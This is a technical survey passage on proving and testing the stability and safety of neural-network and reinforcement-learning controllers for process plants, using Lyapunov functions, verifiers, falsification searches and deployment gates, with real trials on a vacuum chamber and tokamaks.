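With a disturbance of up to ±0.2, the next deviation can be as large as 0.15|x| + 0.2, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.2/0.85 = 0.235. The tank temperature therefore approaches the band within ±0.235 °C of its setpoint and, once inside, stays there. A constant disturbance of 0.2 holds the temperature at the edge of this band, so no tighter bound exists.

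Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a general version of this argument. If

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(d)

and ψ(d) never exceeds ν, then the plant cannot leave any level set with c of at least ν/κ. In the example, V(x⁺) ≤ 0.15V(x) + 1.18d², so κ is 0.85, ν is 0.047, and ν/κ is 0.055, the square of 0.235.

### Nonlinear policies and delayed readings

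The same V works for many nonlinear policies. Suppose the policy's graph lies between the lines u = −k₁x and u = −k₂x, which engineers call a sector condition and write as

(u + k₁x)(u + k₂x) ≤ 0.

In any given state, such a policy acts like u = −kx for some k between k₁ and k₂, so V is multiplied by (0.9 − 0.5k)². For a sector from 0 to 3, this factor is at most 0.81, so V falls by at least 19% a minute. The proof uses no other facts about the network. It also covers saturation, because a heater that stops at its limit only lowers k. The widest sector that works for this loop matches the stable range of slopes found earlier, from just above −0.2 to just below 3.8. The policy u = −1.5x would therefore remain stable even if the heater were 2.5 times as strong as expected.

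A sector limits the size of the action relative to the deviation, not the local slope, so a network can have a steep step at 1 °C and still pass if it stays between the two lines. But it must output exactly zero at x = 0, which ordinary training does not ensure. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ensure this by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at every state. They point out that two earlier methods got this wrong, so the target was not an equilibrium and the convergence guarantees were unsound.

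Delay breaks the proof more thoroughly. Suppose each reading arrives a minute late, and the tank is at its setpoint now but was 1 °C too hot a minute ago. The controller still cools it, the next deviation is −0.75 °C, and x² rises from 0 to 0.56. The present temperature no longer determines the next one, so the state has to include the previous reading, and V has to depend on both. For u(t) = −1.5x(t−1), a function that works is

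V = x(t)² − 0.9·x(t)·x(t−1) + 0.75·x(t−1)².

V is positive unless both deviations are zero, and it falls by exactly 25% a minute while the heater stays within its range. V also gives a bound on overshoot. If both deviations are 1 °C, V is 0.85, and no state with V at or below 0.85 has a deviation above 1.08 °C.

With this function, the proof covers nonlinear policies in a sector from 0.08 to 1.71, which is less than half as wide as the sector without the delay. Another function might cover a somewhat wider sector, but none could extend the sector past 2, where even a linear policy stops being stable.

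### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

Finding V by hand is hard for a larger plant. If the plant and policy are both linear, so that x⁺ = (A + BK)x, a computer can search for a suitable matrix P and use V = xᵀPx. Vernade and colleagues show that this V works if (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P has no positive eigenvalue. Strict stability requires all the eigenvalues to be negative.

To include a network, an engineer replaces it with quadratic constraints that its outputs must satisfy. The sector condition is one of these. The example loop shows how the proof uses it. For any action u,

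V(x⁺) − V(x) = (0.9x + 0.5u)² − x² = −0.19x² − 0.05u² + 0.3·u(u + 3x).

If the policy is in the sector from 0 to 3, then u(u + 3x) is never positive, so V falls whenever x is not zero. The only difficult step was finding the multiplier 0.3.

The same method applies to each neuron. A ReLU neuron with input y and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and a semidefinite program (a type of optimisation over matrices) searches for P and all the multipliers at once. If it finds them, they prove stability for the trained network.

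The search for a Lyapunov function can fail even when the loop is stable, because the constraints usually allow many functions besides the actual network. The method also requires either a linear plant or quadratic constraints on the plant's nonlinear parts. Li and colleagues write in their tutorial that such methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of parallel computing on graphics processors.

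### The region of attraction

For a nonlinear or saturating loop, convergence often depends on where the plant starts. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the plant converges to its target. In the runaway version of the example loop, even the lowest heater setting cannot cool the tank once it is 5 °C or more above the setpoint (see the section on safety filters). With u = −1.5x, the tank converges from every smaller deviation, so the region of attraction is all temperatures less than 5 °C from the setpoint.

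A proof usually certifies only part of this region. If an engineer had checked the decrease of V only up to 3 °C, the certified region would end there. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, a 2026 paper, a solver called dReal certified a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. V also decreased well outside the certified region, so the controller probably works from more starting states than the proof covers.

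With several state variables, the engineer typically checks V over a box and then keeps only the largest level set of V that fits inside. This excludes the corners of the box, because a plant that starts there could leave the box while V is still falling.

Researchers report the size of the certified region as an area for two state variables and as a volume for more. These figures mix units, such as radians and radians per second, so they can be compared only for the same system. Ratios of volumes can also mislead, because with six state variables, a region with 150,000 times the volume is only about seven times as wide in each direction.

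### Learning the policy and the function together

Most recent proofs for neural controllers represent V by a second network and train it alongside the policy. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, a 2021 paper, did this with a verifier that found the states where the conditions failed worst, and used those states for further training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a current version of the procedure:

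1. Train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator.
2. Train V to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for that policy.
3. Train both together to reduce max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), where δ is a safety margin, and keep adding states where a gradient search finds violations.
4. Divide the region into cells, and have a verifier compute an upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) in each. If any bound is not negative, return to step 3 with the counterexamples.

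The training in step 3 uses a finite number of states, so it cannot prove stability. The proof comes from step 4 and applies to the trained network itself, so it is valid even if the training went badly.

Several of their designs for V satisfy the first two conditions automatically, leaving only the decrease in V to verify. One is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network built so that different inputs always give different outputs.

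On a simulated pendulum, this design gave an average certified area of 821 over five runs, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic V. On a vehicle that follows a circular path, the quadratic V did better, with 56 against 24, so a neural V is not always worth the extra effort. The pendulum was also easy to control, since its motor was about eight times as strong as gravity.

Most such proofs exclude a small region around the target, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero there and numerical bounds cannot confirm its sign. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their result therefore does not establish asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues (2025) instead exclude a small level set and prove that the plant enters it in finite time and never leaves. The plant could still oscillate inside the set, but this would hardly matter to a plant engineer if the set corresponds to a few hundredths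 of a degree.

### The largest systems with a proof

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains networks on small boxes of states instead of single counterexamples. The method adds the verifier's bound on the worst violation in each box to the training loss, and splits in two any box that still fails. Like the verifier-in-the-loop training in the previous section, it favours networks that are easy to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, the LSNC-ReLU networks in VNN-COMP 2026 came from this technique.

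The table compares its result for a drone that moves in a vertical plane with those of the 2025 method.

| System | State variables | What was shown | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone (Shi and colleagues) | 6 | V falls throughout the certified region | 49 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 4 | V falls throughout the region, outside a small inner set | 21 hours |
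| Planar drone (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 6 | The drone cannot leave a certain set | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 12 | Over a million simulated paths converged; no proof | – |

Shi and colleagues also verified a planar drone that has to estimate its state from sensor readings, in 0.8 hours. The previous best method took 8.9 hours and certified a region 164 times smaller. That method, from the 2024 paper *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, had produced the first formal neural certificate for this problem.

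The large gap in time between the two planar drones comes mainly from the kind of model. Shi and colleagues verify a discrete-time model, which only requires comparing V at successive samples. The 2025 method uses differential equations, so the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's rate of change, which is much harder to bound tightly. However, the discrete-time proof does not cover the motion between samples.

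The 2025 paper also reports regions far larger than earlier ones, including the factor of 150,000 for the planar drone. But a search for counterexamples to that region found none, which is weaker evidence than a proof. In the paper's cart test, every sampled path converged after the first stage of training, yet the search found counterexamples and formal verification failed in every run. A second stage that trained on counterexamples raised the success rate of formal verification to 100%.

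None of these systems is a process plant, although a stirred-tank reactor with two state variables would be small enough for these methods. The more serious limitation for deep RL is that the training aims for a controller that can be proved stable over a large region of attraction, rather than for the highest return. An engineer who already has a policy trained for energy savings would have to find a Lyapunov function for it, and might have to change the policy to make the proof succeed.

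### Adding a Lyapunov condition to reinforcement learning

Some researchers keep the reward and add a Lyapunov condition to the training. A tempting candidate for V is the critic's estimate of future cost, since it already exists. But discounting can prevent this cost from falling. If L(x) is the exact discounted future cost and c is the cost of the present step, then L(x) = c + γL(x⁺), so L falls only if

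c > (1 − γ)·L(x).

The runaway loop from the first section, with γ = 0.5, violates this condition. At 1 °C the future cost is 3.25 and the present step's cost is 1.09, less than half of that. One minute later the future cost has risen to 4.32. With γ = 0.99, the present step's cost has to be only 1% of the future total, a much weaker requirement but still not automatically met.

Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, used this candidate on a simulated stirred-tank reactor from PC-Gym. The policy set the cooling-water temperature between 250 and 350 K, and the reward was the negative squared temperature error. They trained PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG with and without two extra penalties on the critic. For the last three algorithms, the penalties were

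λ_pos·max(0, Q) + λ_der·max(0, Q_previous − Q).

The first penalty is meant to keep the candidate Lyapunov function, −Q, positive, and the second to make it fall over time. The researchers tested each policy in 20 episodes and compared it with a nonlinear MPC controller that had the exact model. The setpoint changed after 15 minutes. Without the penalties, PPO and SAC overshot and oscillated after the change. Adding the penalties reduced overshoot and variability for all four algorithms. The paper graphs these improvements but does not state their size.

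The better control is useful, but the penalties do not test Lyapunov's conditions. Since the reward is never positive, the true Q cannot be positive either, so the first penalty only corrects errors in the critic. The second uses Q_previous, the critic's estimate for the same data one training update earlier, so it discourages the estimate from falling during training. A Lyapunov condition instead compares the plant's present state with its next one. For PPO, the signs in the printed formula are the opposite of those in the text's explanation, which may be a misprint.

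The improvement plausibly came from the penalties steadying the critic's learning. The 20 test episodes had the same starting conditions and setpoints and differed mainly in measurement noise, which ranged from 0% to 0.5%. Stability was therefore only observed in simulation, and from very few starting states.

*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) applies a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition for safety to states sampled from stored experience. A backup controller takes over if the policy cannot satisfy both conditions. This method is closer to Lyapunov's argument, but checking samples cannot establish that the Lyapunov condition holds in the states between them.

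*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a Lyapunov method to keep expected cumulative costs within a budget, rather than to prove that a plant is stable. The budget is a constraint on an average, of the kind described earlier.

### Stability theorems that depend on the training

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, go further and offer a stability theorem. They consider an attacker who adds a false signal to the controller's commands, and train a policy with a Lyapunov-based version of SAC so that the plant follows a well-controlled reference model. The property they aim to prove is exponential stability in mean square:

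E[‖x(k)‖²] ≤ η·‖x(0)‖²·φᵏ, with η > 0 and φ between 0 and 1.

For the example loop with u = −1.5x and no disturbance, this holds with η = 1 and φ = 0.0225. Wu and colleagues say they prove stability "by solely using data", and they illustrate the method on a simulated satellite and a simulated robot arm.

For a particular trained network, the theorem is best read as a conditional proof. Recorded data cover finitely many states, so we must assume that a Lyapunov condition fitted to them also holds at other states. The definition is also strict because it requires the error to vanish. As explained in the section on steady offset, a policy without memory can exactly cancel only one constant disturbance, so the guarantee cannot hold for one such policy under every bounded attack.

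The 2023 conference paper *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* has a similar gap. It designs the cost so that the optimal value function has the properties of both a Lyapunov and a barrier function, which makes the optimal policy stable and safe. But that value function is hard to obtain in closed form, and the proof does not cover a network that only approximates it.

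For batch plants, researchers can use a stability guarantee from iterative learning control, an established method that corrects each batch using the errors of the previous one. Suppose the same disturbance leaves the example tank 0.6 °C too hot at a certain minute of every batch. If the next batch lowers the heating by 0.6 units one minute earlier, the error falls to 0.3 °C, then to 0.15 °C in the batch after that. Stability here means that errors shrink from batch to batch, because a single batch is too short for a definition based on unlimited time.

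*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a controller to guide an RL agent. A Kalman filter, which combines a model with noisy measurements, estimates the plant's state and the disturbances. Iterative learning control uses these estimates to make corrections between batches and within a batch. The agent first learns offline, guided by this controller. On the plant, a weighted combination of the two controllers allows a gradual transition to the agent alone.

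Their analysis assumes a linear model along the batch's planned course and random disturbances with no pattern over time. It ignores differences in starting state between batches, on the grounds that their effect fades. Under these assumptions, an engineer can prove that the iterative learning controller converges. The trained network would need its own proof, which becomes more important as the network takes over more of the control. The guarantee matters most when a heat-releasing reaction strays far from its planned course, but the linear model would no longer hold there.

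## Testing a controller before it is deployed

Most industrial plants are too large for a reachability or Lyapunov proof. An engineer can still run the policy in a simulator many times, under varied disturbances and faults, and count the failures. The count gives a statistical upper bound on how often the policy fails, but only in that simulator and over the range of conditions the engineer chose.

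### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the engineer can reject any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. The reactor that Bo and colleagues protected with their Safety Supervisor stayed in its safe set for 10,000 episodes, so its failure rate in that simulator is probably below 0.03%.

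To show that a controller's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,000. When each run covers a day of operation, 30,000 runs cover 82 simulated years. A fast simulator can do this, but some detailed ones are too slow. If each run took two days to compute, the test would occupy a hundred computers for 600 days.

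The rule applies only if the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose 100 candidate policies all fail in 1.5% of runs. If the engineer tests each one in 300 runs, about one of them will by luck finish without a failure, and the engineer would wrongly conclude from the rule that its failure rate is below 1%. The engineer can avoid this error by testing the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

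### Searching for failures

Testing under random conditions is an inefficient way to find a rare failure. In falsification, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose conditions in which the controller is more likely to break a requirement. The program needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, called robustness. For a temperature limit, robustness is the smallest margin between the temperature and the limit during the run.

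In the first section's example loop with the proportional controller, the limit was 5 °C and hot feed arrived for two minutes. A disturbance of 2 a minute leaves a margin of 1.8 °C, and one of 3 leaves 0.2 °C. Both runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the disturbance grows, so the search tries a larger disturbance next. At 3.5 the margin is −0.65 °C, so the search has found a failure.

With several uncertain conditions the direction is harder to see. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to the margins observed so far. For any untried set of conditions w, this statistical model gives a predicted margin m(w) and a standard deviation σ(w), which is large far from earlier runs. The next run uses the conditions with the lowest value of

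m(w) − √β·σ(w),

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose √β is 2. Conditions with a predicted margin of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 score 1.4, while conditions with a margin of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 score 0.1. The program tries the second set, because its true margin could easily be much lower than predicted.

Many requirements combine several conditions, such as "reach the target or stay below a speed". The combined margin then has kinks that a Gaussian process fits badly, so Ghosh and colleagues model each condition separately and then combine the predictions. On a small test function, this method found the minimum in about five steps in all 15 trials, while a single model of the combined function needed more than 35 steps and failed in five trials.

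They also tested policies trained with PPO and DDPG on two simulated control tasks. On a robot arm with six uncertain parameters, they compared 200 guided runs with 200 random ones and repeated the comparison ten times. The random runs found no failures in three of the ten repeats, while the guided runs found failures in all ten. An engineer who relied on random testing could therefore have passed or rejected the same policy by chance.

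*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a language model. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of recent runs and the moment at which the margin was smallest, and then proposes the next input. For a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, it can infer from the names alone that full throttle with no braking is worth trying. A small model given the names and the requirement needed an average of 1.4 simulations to break the speed limit. Given only numbered inputs, it needed an average of 25.2 and failed in one of ten runs.

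With a stronger model, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 entrants in ARCH-COMP's falsification category. On six of them, it found a failure in the first simulation of every run. It found no failures on four others, including the only one from a process plant, but it had at most 100 simulations per run, while the other tools had 1,500.

### Why a failed search says little about frequency

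That process plant is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists no violation found by any tool, including a newer Bayesian method called ConBO-LS. But in 2025, according to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, found a violation of the same requirement in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average.

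The random baseline in the 2026 report found no violation on the condenser in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.02% of the inputs it draws break the requirement. This is compatible with FReaK's result, because the right search can easily find a failure that is very rare among random inputs. The tools could also choose the shape of their input signals, so FReaK may have searched inputs that the random baseline never draws.

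The 3/n rule does not apply to a guided search, because each run depends on the results of earlier runs, so the runs are not independent draws from the plant's operating conditions. A thousand guided runs without a failure may all have missed the region where the controller fails. Finding a failure on the first attempt does not show how often it would occur in operation either, because no driver may ever hold full throttle for 20 seconds.

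Some methods try to derive a guarantee from a search. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if m(w) − √β·σ(w) is positive for all conditions in the stated range, then with high probability none of them causes a failure. The proof requires a known bound on how sharply the margin can vary, but in an unstable plant the margin can vary more sharply than any reasonable bound allows. In the runaway version of the example loop, suppose the limit is 8 °C above the setpoint and the policy is u = −1.5x. A tank that starts 4.99 °C above its setpoint cools down, and its smallest margin is 3.01 °C. One that starts 5.01 °C above is almost 20 °C above the setpoint after 40 minutes, a margin of −11.7 °C. A smooth model fitted only to runs in which the tank cools down would not predict this drop.

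Part-X, another method in the competition, estimates what share of the possible inputs cause a failure. For the condenser with a fixed input shape, the upper 95% bound on that share was 0.0027%. But for one requirement on a car's gearbox, the report lists an upper bound of zero, even though Part-X found violations in all ten trials. Random sampling found a violation after 74 simulations on average, so the true share must be around 1%. An engineer should check such a bound against plain random runs before using it.

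### From stress tests to a deployment decision

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a guided search with a statistical calibration and ends with a decision about the policy. Each test scenario is described by stress parameters. These are sensor noise, delay and drift in the papermaking simulator, and the 21 standard disturbances plus noise and sticking valves in the Tennessee Eastman process.

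Each run gets a deployability score,

f = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·CVaR + 0.2·t/H),

where v is the violation rate, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, t is the time the plant needs to recover and H is the length of the run. A run fails if f is below 0.8. The score allows a good result on one term to offset a bad one on another. If v is the share of time outside the limits, a papermaking run with v = 0.10, a CVaR of 0.3 and a recovery time of 48 minutes out of 480 scores 0.84 and passes. That may be acceptable for the moisture of paper, which is one of the limits here, but not for the pressure in a reactor.

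The engineer then writes a deployment contract, which states how likely each scenario is in operation. In the experiments, 70% of scenarios were normal and 30% stressed. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from this distribution. A papermaking run lasts eight hours, so a policy that counts as safe could still fail about once a week.

The search looks for the boundary between passing and failing scenarios. It again uses a Gaussian process, with predicted score μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and picks the scenario with the highest value of

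−|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x).

The first term favours scenarios near the boundary and the second favours uncertain ones. The third favours those that the contract makes likely, and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. With the paper's scaling, the third term can reach 10, while the first two cannot exceed magnitudes of 1 and 2 respectively. The formula could therefore steer the search towards likely scenarios and away from the boundary, although the plotted samples do cluster near it.

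A small neural network, the certifier, takes summary statistics from the search and outputs a risk rating p̂ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues correct for possible errors in these ratings with conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on cases with known answers to bound its error on the next case.

For calibration they train 500 other policies and determine whether each is safe by running it on fresh scenarios from the contract. A safe policy gets an error score of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p̂, so the score is large when the certifier rated an unsafe policy as low-risk. They sort the 500 scores and take the 451st smallest, q, which about 10% of policies exceed. The decision for a new policy is then:

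- **Deploy** if p̂ + q is at most 0.05.
- **No-Deploy** if p̂ is above 0.05.
- **Abstain** otherwise, and leave the plant to a PID or MPC backup controller.

Suppose 60 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, and the eleventh-highest rating among those 60 is 0.97. Then q is 0.03, so the rule deploys policies rated at most 0.02 and abstains between 0.02 and 0.05. If the eleventh-highest rating were 0.90, q would be 0.10 and the rule could not deploy any policy, however safe. In general, the rule can deploy a policy only if at most 49 calibration policies are unsafe yet rated below 0.95.

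### Results in two simulators

Jang and colleagues report the false-go rate, which is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe, and coverage, which is the share of policies that get a definite answer. The table compares their method with other deployment gates, using averages over the two simulators.

| Gate | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85% coverage | Search runs per policy |
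|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Boundary search without the contract term | – | – | 7.2% | 185 |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |

In the main comparison, the method had a false-go rate of 4.4% with 152 runs, against 8.6% with 280 to 320 runs. The closest competitor was the ordinary boundary search in the third row. The method used 18% fewer runs than that search and had a false-go rate a third lower. Its rate was 3.7% on papermaking and 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman. The option to abstain contributed most, since removing it raised the rate to 16.4%.

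Abstaining is safe only if the backup controller is safe. In the same comparison, the false-go rate was 11.2% for robust MPC and 22.3% for PID, so by this measure the backup controllers were less reliable than the policies that passed.

An engineer with one policy to judge could use a simpler test with almost the same number of runs. If 153 random scenarios from the contract produce at most three failures, the policy's failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A policy that truly fails in 1% of scenarios would pass this test 93% of the time. The test needs no certifier and avoids the 250,000 runs needed to label 500 calibration policies on 500 scenarios each. The paper's baselines do not appear to include this test. The boundary search does map the conditions in which failures begin, which helps an engineer improve the policy.

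### What the 10% guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that a new policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and deployed. An unsafe policy can be deployed only if its rating is at most 0.05 − q, which makes its error score at least 0.95 + q. This is above q, and at most 10% of new policies have an error score above q.

The paper's abstract calls this a false-go guarantee, but the false-go rate has a different denominator. The guarantee counts unsafe deployments as a share of all policies tested, and the false-go rate counts them as a share of those deployed. For 1,000 tested policies, the two can differ widely:

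| Deployed | Deployed and unsafe | Share of all policies tested | False-go rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 35 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 800 | 100 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 500 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

All four rows satisfy the guarantee, including the last, in which every deployed policy is unsafe. Deploying every candidate untested would also satisfy it if fewer than 10% of them were unsafe. The theorem therefore does not ensure the measured 4.4%, which is an experimental result. The published figures are not enough to calculate the joint probability exactly, because coverage includes the No-Deploy decisions, but it is at most 4.4% of 88.6%, or 3.9%.

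*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a gate for individual robot actions. It sets the gate's threshold by limiting the same kind of joint event, so its target should be read just as carefully.

### Policies and conditions outside the calibration

The proof assumes that the new policy and the calibration policies are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The new policy's error score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration policies' scores. Jang and colleagues approximate exchangeability by training policies with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds.

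An engineer would usually pick the policy with the highest return from such a pool, rather than one at random. As the section on limits explained, a high return can come from running close to a limit. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt has a 10% chance of deploying an unsafe policy, and the engineer retrains after every refusal, the chance of deploying an unsafe one within ten independent attempts can reach 65%.

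The guarantee also depends on the contract's mix of scenarios. Under the mix of 70% normal and 30% stressed scenarios, a policy that never fails in normal scenarios but fails in 15% of stressed ones fails 4.5% of the time overall, so it counts as safe. If stressed conditions make up 60% of real operation, the same policy fails 9% of the time. In the experiments, the false-go rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when the contract was off by 10%, and to 19.4% when it was off by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends recomputing a policy's certificate during operation and halting deployment if it exceeds the tolerance.

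Jang and colleagues did not test any policy on a physical plant. They checked the papermaking simulator against production records, but the simulator is proprietary, and they describe their guarantees as relative to it. They recommend running the policy in shadow mode before deployment, so that it receives live measurements but its actions do not reach the plant. This can reveal strange actions and differences between simulated and real readings, but not whether the loop would oscillate or drift under the policy, because the existing controller still controls the plant.

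## Learned controllers on real plants

After shadow mode, an engineer connects the policy to the actuators. Its actions then affect the readings it receives, and the plant producing those readings never quite matches the simulator. Trials on real equipment give some idea of how large a mismatch a policy can tolerate, although in almost every case the people who built or bought the controller also measured the result.

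### How a plant comes to differ from its simulator

A simulator contains errors from the start, and the plant keeps changing afterwards. Dirt builds up on heat exchangers, valves wear, engineers move equipment, and production shifts to new temperatures or flow rates. The table shows how these changes affect the example loop if the policy stays at u = −1.5x.

| Change in the plant | What happens to a deviation | Offset for d = 0.2 (°C) |
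|---|---|---|
| None | Shrinks to 15% each minute | 0.24 |
| Fouling halves the heater's strength | Shrinks to 53% each minute | 0.42 |
| A new heater is twice as strong | Overshoots and shrinks to 60% each minute | 0.13 |
| Readings arrive one minute late | Oscillates, shrinking by 13% a minute | 0.24 |
| Readings arrive two minutes late | Oscillates, growing by 4% a minute until the heater saturates | Never settles |
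| The reaction starts to heat the tank (1.2 in place of 0.9) | Shrinks to 45% each minute, but runs away from above 4 °C | 0.36 |

The loop stays stable when the heater's strength halves or doubles, but two minutes of delay make it oscillate. Moving a thermometer further down the pipe can therefore do more harm than fitting a much larger heater. Routine operation would hardly reveal the change in the last row, because small deviations still die out.

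Developers often vary the simulator randomly during training so that the policy has to work on many slightly different plants, which makes it more conservative. If training covers heaters up to twice the normal strength together with a one-minute delay, the slope has to stay below 1, and the offset with the normal heater rises to at least 0.33 °C. Developers can also add an integral term to remove the offset left by a mismatch between simulator and plant, or train the policy on the plant itself instead of a simulator.

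### A vacuum chamber with a moved gas inlet

IFMIF-DONES, a particle accelerator under construction in Spain, will test materials for fusion reactors. Its engineers built a prototype, MuVacAS, that copies the last stretch of the beamline, where a controlled flow of argon holds the near-vacuum at a chosen pressure. Rodriguez-Llorente, Morant Navascués and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Pressure Control in MuVacAS via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to set that flow and then ran it on the prototype.

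The researchers first recorded about nine hours of operation at one sample a second. A script varied the argon flow smoothly and at random between 0 and 1 standard cubic centimetre per minute, while 12 sensors along the line measured the pressure. The researchers left out two sensors in a noisy low-pressure region. Because the pressures ranged from about a millionth to a thousandth of a millibar, the researchers used the logarithms of the readings.

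The researchers trained a neural network, a Fourier neural operator, on these data to act as the simulator. It takes the current argon flow and the pressures along the whole line and predicts the pressures one step later. Because it processes the spatial frequencies of the pressure profile, it can relate distant points on the line. The researchers kept a fifth of the roughly 30,000 steps in the data for testing.

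They trained the policy in this learned simulator with PPO. Its three inputs are the pressure in the collision chamber at the end of the line, the target pressure and the present argon flow. Its output is the new flow. The reward is

r = exp(−4·|p − p*|),

where p and p* are the base-10 logarithms of the actual and target pressure. A pressure exactly on target earns 1, one that is 10% too high earns 0.85, and one that is twice the target earns 0.30. The reward contains no penalty for moving the valve or for crossing a pressure limit. Training took 270,000 steps, which would have lasted 75 hours on the real machine at one step per second.

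When the researchers collected the data, the argon entered at the collision chamber. For lack of time, they tested the policy with the inlet further away, as in the layout planned for the final accelerator. This changed how the pressure responded to the flow, and the policy needed more control actions to reach and hold its targets, but it still did so. In one test the target changed every 50 seconds, and the pressure did not fully reach each new value before the next change, though it did with longer intervals. An automatic shutdown would trigger if the pressure exceeded its limits, and an operator could take over at any time.

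The third input, the present flow, may explain part of this robustness. It lets the policy learn to raise or lower the flow until the pressure is right, much as an integral term does. A policy that computes the flow from the pressures alone would rely on a relation that changed when the inlet moved. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The paper reports that PID controllers tuned for the old layout did not perform satisfactorily in the new one, and concludes that deep RL generalises better. The comparison supports only the claim that this policy coped with an unplanned change better than one set of PID gains did. An engineer who moved a gas inlet would normally retune the PID controller, which might take little more than a new bump test. The paper gives no error figures for PID and leaves a proper benchmark, with the inlet back in its original place, to future work.

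Such a policy would need two further changes before the accelerator could use it. The learned simulator may be least accurate in the steady or slowly changing states where a pressure controller mostly operates, because the random flow profiles contained few of them. The researchers also plan to remove the collision chamber sensor from the policy's inputs, but that sensor provides the present policy's only pressure reading.

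### Plasma control in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma away from the walls. The plasma can move within milliseconds, and an elongated plasma is unstable without control, so tokamaks are a demanding test of a policy's speed and stability. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control by RL on five machines: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

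Their own controller for starting up a plasma has run only in simulation, but they mapped the targets for which it works. In 1,024 simulated start-ups, it held the required type of plasma configuration to the end in 73% of cases with target currents of 200 to 250 kA, and in 28% of cases with 300 to 350 kA. They suspect that many of the failed targets exceed what the machine can do without extra heating. Operators could use such a map to see which targets to avoid on the real machine, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

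*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes SAC policies trained to control the plasma in DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in the United States. The policies turn raw magnetic measurements into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. The usual method first computes the plasma's shape from the measurements and then applies PID control. The researchers let the policy take over near the end of a discharge, so that a failure would not spoil other experiments, and extended its time in control from half a second to three seconds.

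In that longer test, the plasma received more heating than in the discharge used for training. The policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. The higher pressure pushed the plasma outwards, while the policy's total coil current was 15% lower than in the reference case. In simulated training the plasma had always cooled during an episode, so the policy had little training on plasmas that stayed hot.

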